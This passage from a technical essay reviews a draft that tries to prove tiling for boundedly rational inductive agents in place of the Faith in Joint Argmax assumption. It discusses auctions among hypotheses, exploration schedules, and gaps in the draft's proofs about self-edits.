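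Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own computations and be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. It would refuse to pay if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had already computed, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare and accepted the loss.

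Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between what an agent computes and what it observes, and thought that bargaining between agents that predict each other could easily produce cases like the mugging on a digit of pi. The commenter was not convinced by the first point, arguing that if an agent has a fixed prior over possible worlds and a fixed channel for observations, whatever it works out internally counts as computation. The commenter also suggested that an agent that expected cases like the mugging could commit itself in advance. Soto replied that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

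The proposal is attractive for a bounded agent because the agent no longer needs to consult an inductor's earliest prices. But the agent would not tile without a further assumption, because before it computed the digit it would want to edit itself to pay, just as a causal agent does before the coin lands. A tiling theorem for this agent would have to assume that nobody rewards it for what it would have done if a computation had come out differently. Soto's point about bargaining is a reason to doubt that assumption when other agents can predict this one well.

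## A tiling argument for agents that learn the value of their choices

Faith in Joint Argmax requires an agent to know how good its next move will be before it knows the move. People can often do this from experience. A chess player who has won 70 percent of a thousand games against the same opponent can estimate a 0.7 probability of winning the next one without foreseeing its moves. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online draft, tries to replace the assumption with this kind of learning. Its model of a learner comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023).

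### Agents that test promises

A boundedly rational inductive agent faces an endless series of decisions. On each round t it sees a finite set of options, picks one, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which may include every program that runs within some time limit. On each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Write eₜ for the agent's estimate and hₜ for a hypothesis's promise. Oesterheld and colleagues impose two requirements:

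- No overestimation: in the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most zero.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation on some rounds. On those tests, the running total of rₜ − hₜ has to fall without limit.

So the agent can keep rejecting an attractive promise only if the promise keeps proving false. This is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. Let the $5 bill be worth 0.5 and the $10 bill 1, and suppose that an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" promises more on every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test pays exactly what the hypothesis promised, so the hypothesis's running total stays at zero and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate therefore rises to 1. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate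 on average, it has to take the $10 on nearly every round. With a logical inductor, a rich trader could protect a false belief about the $10 because the agent never took it, whereas this agent has to test it.

The same reasoning applies to questions that are too hard to compute. In one example, the agent chooses between a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi and a known reward. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the known reward is below 0.5 and the known reward when it is above 0.5. In another example, a safe option gives 0.5, and a gamble gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the safe option and 0 if it picks the gamble. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option runs into a contradiction, because whichever option it picks, the other would have given more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that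 it gets nothing whenever it gambles, and settles on the safe option.

Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave the rewards of untaken options undefined, because judging an agent against those rewards can lead it to earn less. They show this with a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes option A with probability p, then A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and option B always gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75, and one that always takes B earns 0.25. But an agent that tries to minimise regret, its shortfall against the best option available on the round, will always take B, because its regret is then zero, compared with 0.25 for always taking A.

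### How the agent decides what to test

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. In their example, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) on round n.

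The agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance. In this example, the total allowance is about 24 after a million rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.00002 per round on average. Few guarantees in this subject are numerical. But the agent may take a very long time to find a good option. Suppose hypothesis number 10 would always deliver 0.9, and some earlier hypothesis always bids 0.5. Number 10 can't win until its allowance has added up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

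Like a logical inductor, the agent has to use more computing time than the programs it learns from. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute which option the agent was about to pick, recommend a different one with a promise of 1, and never be tested.

The theory is myopic, in that the agent learns to get the most from the present round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. This is a serious limitation for tiling, because the effects of a rewrite usually come later.

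### A draft without a named author

The draft was online by June 2026 and has no date or author's name. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it was probably finished after that. The site belongs to someone who signs as Ed, a PhD student in mathematics who works on alignment and quantitative finance. It also lists a paper on cyclic ablation, a method of repeatedly removing features from a language model. This matches Eduard Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), so Kapelko probably wrote the draft. Nobody appears to have published a response to it or checked its proofs, some of which contain slips.

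### Errors that add up

The draft starts from Theorem 3 of Demski and colleagues, in which an agent at observation o considers an edit m that would force a response r to another observation o′. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so an error of ε in that assumption produces an error of ε in the final inequality.

The draft then relaxes Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, which require the agent to be certain that different descriptions of its response to o′ pick out the same action. Let C and D be suppositions that use two such descriptions, and let G be the event that the descriptions agree. When G holds, C and D amount to the same supposition, so they can differ in value only when G fails. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so

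E(u | C) ≤ E(u | D) + P(not G | C) + P(not G | D)

If the agent has a 2 percent doubt about G under one supposition and a 3 percent doubt under the other, this step of the chain loses at most 0.05. The errors only add, so with a further 0.01 from Faith in Joint Argmax and 0.02 from Knowledge of Decision Procedure, no edit looks more than 0.08 better than the best ordinary action.

The errors can still be large, because they are conditional probabilities, and dividing by a small probability magnifies them. To limit this, the draft considers only suppositions whose probability stays above some fixed level. The problem remains, though, because the draft also assumes that the agent's policy settles on one action, and the chain requires the bound for the other actions too.

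### Why the average error goes to zero

To make the errors shrink, the draft has the agent face the same problem over and over. On every round it gives a response a to o and a response b to o′, and it receives a reward that averages W(a, b) for that pair. Let v be the value of the best pair. For each pair and each small margin δ, the agent's list contains a hypothesis that recommends the pair and promises W(a, b) − δ. The proof then has four steps:

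1. The hypothesis for the best pair promises v − δ and delivers v on average. Its running total rises with every test, so the agent can't reject it forever, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at v − δ or higher.
2. The agent doesn't overestimate on average, so its average reward is also at least v − δ in the limit. This holds for every δ, so the average reward is at least v.
3. No pair is worth more than v, so the average reward can't be higher than v either.
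4. The average value of the pairs the agent picks is therefore v in the limit, and its average shortfall goes to zero.

If the best pair beats all others by at least 0.1, an average shortfall of 0.001 means the agent picks a worse pair on at most 1 percent of rounds.

This is an attractive answer to the problem with Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent comes to expect about v from its own choices because they have yielded about v in the past. However, the final theorem about edits uses a logical inductor's conditional expectations, and the draft never shows that these agree with the estimate in step 1. Instead, the draft treats the shortfall in the agent's reward as the error in its expectations. These can differ, since an agent may receive 0.9 on every round while its inductor's expectation for "whatever I pick" is still 0.75.

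The learner also picks both responses in a single maximisation over pairs. In the red and green button problem, it would compare the four pairs and press green twice. UDT 1.1 chooses this way, but the point of using UDT 1.0 was to have one decision rely on another that the agent had not yet made.

The draft's main conclusion is also only about averages. Write [x]⁺ for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise. For every edit m, the draft aims to show that

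the average over rounds 1 to T of [ Eₜ(u | o ↦ m) − max_a Eₜ(u | o ↦ a) ]⁺ goes to 0

where a ranges over the ordinary actions. Suppose the quantity in brackets is 1 on every square-numbered round (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 on all others. The first 10,000 rounds contain 100 squares, so the average is 0.01. After a million rounds it is 0.001. The average goes to zero, yet the agent never stops having rounds on which it strongly prefers the edit.

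Rare mistakes hardly matter for an agent that bets on digits of pi, but a single mistake may do lasting harm if an agent can permanently rewrite itself. Eisenstat's theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers every turn after some point.

### What the inductor has to get right

The draft uses Eisenstat's Bayesian version of a logical inductor and adds what it calls a Minimal Condition for Rationality. The condition requires rewards to match, on average, the values of the pairs that produce them over any set of rounds that a fast program can pick out. It also requires the inductor's probabilities to be calibrated on such sets, so that events it assigns a probability of 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time.

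The condition doesn't have to hold for everything the inductor has beliefs about. It covers the rewards, the record of which pair the agent chose on which round, and comparisons between the values of pairs and of single responses. The draft argues that, given its other assumptions, this is also the least that will do. If the inductor were badly calibrated about whether two descriptions agree, a trader could bet a fixed fraction of its wealth against the error each time and grow rich. (The proof has the trader selling where it should buy, but the calculation is for buying, so the slip is harmless.)

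It is less clear whether one agent can meet all these requirements. Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether their criterion can be modified to give the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. The draft assumes an agent that satisfies the criterion and has this coherence, but doesn't construct one.

The draft also claims that the agent does not need to separately trust its later self. It values "impose the edit" and "leave my response alone" with the same prices on the same round, so it never has to judge whether a later price will be better than today's. But this works only because the successor uses the same inductor and does no further thinking. The draft leaves open the case where the successor has its own inductor and there are two sets of prices to compare. It suggests that the predecessor could send its successor the list of questions on which it must be reliable,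 an idea borrowed from Demski's work on communication between instances.

### When a better action looks worse

Even if the agent knows the value of every pair, it may not coordinate. The draft gives a case in which action A is better than action B whatever the agent does at o′:

| Action at o | Value with response X at o′ | Value with response Y at o′ | Value by the agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
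| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent believes that if it takes A it will respond to o′ with Y, and that if it takes B it will respond with X. It therefore values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and takes B. If it can also make an edit that looks like A from the outside and forces response X, then by Fine-Grained Fairness the edit is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers it to B.

The draft excludes such cases by assuming branch independence, which means that the agent's beliefs about its response to o′ don't depend on what it does at o. If the agent expected X with probability 0.6 whether it took A or B, A would be worth 0.62 and B 0.52, so it would take A. Branch independence is a strong assumption for an agent whose responses all come from the same program, because each response is then likely to be evidence about the others.

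Independence isn't always necessary. In another of the draft's examples, A is worth 0.9 if X holds and 0.8 otherwise, while B is worth 0.7 if X holds and 0.6 otherwise. The agent gives X a probability of 0.3 if it takes A and 0.6 if it takes B. A still looks better, at 0.83 against 0.66, because the differences between the actions are large enough to outweigh the correlation.

The argument depends more on two further assumptions. The first is that the same action at o is best whatever the response to o′, which rules out the button problem. The second is that the truly best response to o is an ordinary action, not an edit. The draft also assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate. It follows almost immediately that no edit will look better for long, so the conclusion is nearly the same as the second assumption.

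### Settling for a restricted optimum

The draft offers two ways to do without branch independence. One requires instead that the agent's actual action at o be the best one against every possible response to o′. The agent can check this from its own table of values, without knowing how its responses are correlated. The draft's guarantee then holds only for the pairs of observations that pass the check, and the agent settles for the best of these even if a better result is possible elsewhere.

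In the table above, the agent takes B, and A is better in both columns, so the case fails. The button problem fails too, since neither colour is best against both. So the agent gets no guarantee in the cases where its decisions have to fit together. This approach also still assumes that the best response is an ordinary action. The draft leaves open whether an agent could choose its policy so that the best overall result passes the check.

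### Exploring on a schedule

The other way is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but on a smaller and smaller share of rounds. The draft can then drop the assumptions about the table of values, including the one about the best response. In the button problem, an agent could experiment on square-numbered rounds, taking the four pairs in turn. It would then try each pair 25 times this way in the first 10,000 rounds. If it pressed green twice on all other rounds, the experiments would cost $625 in total, or about 6 cents a round. Over a million rounds, the average cost would fall to about 0.6 cents a round.

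The total loss from exploration still grows without limit, and as with any exploration rule, the agent would gain from an edit that cancelled the next experiment that incurs a loss. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* ruled out exploration for a similar reason. In the draft, exploration rounds drop out of the average because they become rare, just as the errors on square-numbered rounds do. Cancelling the whole schedule would gain the agent even more, but that edit would change many responses at once, and the theorem covers only edits that fix a single response. The draft therefore doesn't show that the commitment to explore would survive.

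Exploration also requires the rewards for each pair to have a constant average, and no fast program may be able to pick out rounds on which the average is different. A pair that pays 1 on odd rounds and 0 on even rounds breaks this rule. So does a troll that blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as an experiment, since a fast program can read the schedule of experiments. The corresponding theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues allows the average to change over time as long as a fast program can compute it. Other agents that learn or adapt would often break the draft's stricter rule.

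The draft acknowledges that an agent can't use this approach for a decision it makes only once. Handing control to a permanent successor is usually such a decision.

### The rewrite that the agent never performs

The draft presents it as an advantage that the agent never has to carry out an irreversible edit. It only performs the look-alike m̂, together with the response r that the edit would have forced. But the theorem is about the agent's estimate for the edit itself, so something has to connect that estimate to what the agent has learned from the look-alike. The argument in the draft is as follows:

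1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, making the edit is truly worth W(m̂, r), the value of pretending to make it and giving the forced response anyway.
2. The agent tries that pair infinitely often, so it learns W(m̂, r).
3. Therefore its estimate for the edit approaches W(m̂, r) too.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose the agent has learned that pretending is worth 0.8 but estimates the edit at 0.95, when the two numbers should be equal. The rewards from pretending correct only the estimate for pretending, and the agent never makes the edit, so no reward ever corrects the 0.95. Calibration doesn't help, because it concerns only rounds on which the agent makes the edit. If the best ordinary action is worth 0.8, the edit looks better by 0.15 on every round, so the average difference never goes to zero. The draft uses this step in every version of the theorem, so the gap affects the argument with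 branch independence and both of the arguments that avoid branch independence.

The simplest fix is to assume that the agent's own estimates obey Fine-Grained Fairness. Demski and colleagues do this, since their version of the assumption is about what the agent expects. But then the agent has not learned the connection, and the draft was meant to replace assumptions about the agent's knowledge with learning. A designer could instead supply an explicit utility function from which the agent can prove that the edit and the look-alike are worth the same. That would bring back the restrictions of Eisenstat's theorem, which include ruling out Newcomb-like problems.

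The agent could also make the edit occasionally and observe the result. This would work for an edit that lasts only one round, and the draft could add such edits to the exploration schedule. It is dangerous for permanent edits. An agent that met the full coverage requirement would have to test any hypothesis that kept recommending a rewrite and promising more than the agent expected. The hypothesis's allowance would eventually let it win the auction, and the agent would rewrite itself to find out whether the promise was true. The draft avoids this by giving the agent only hypotheses that recommend ordinary actions, so the agent never tests a rewrite and cannot correct its estimate of one from experience.
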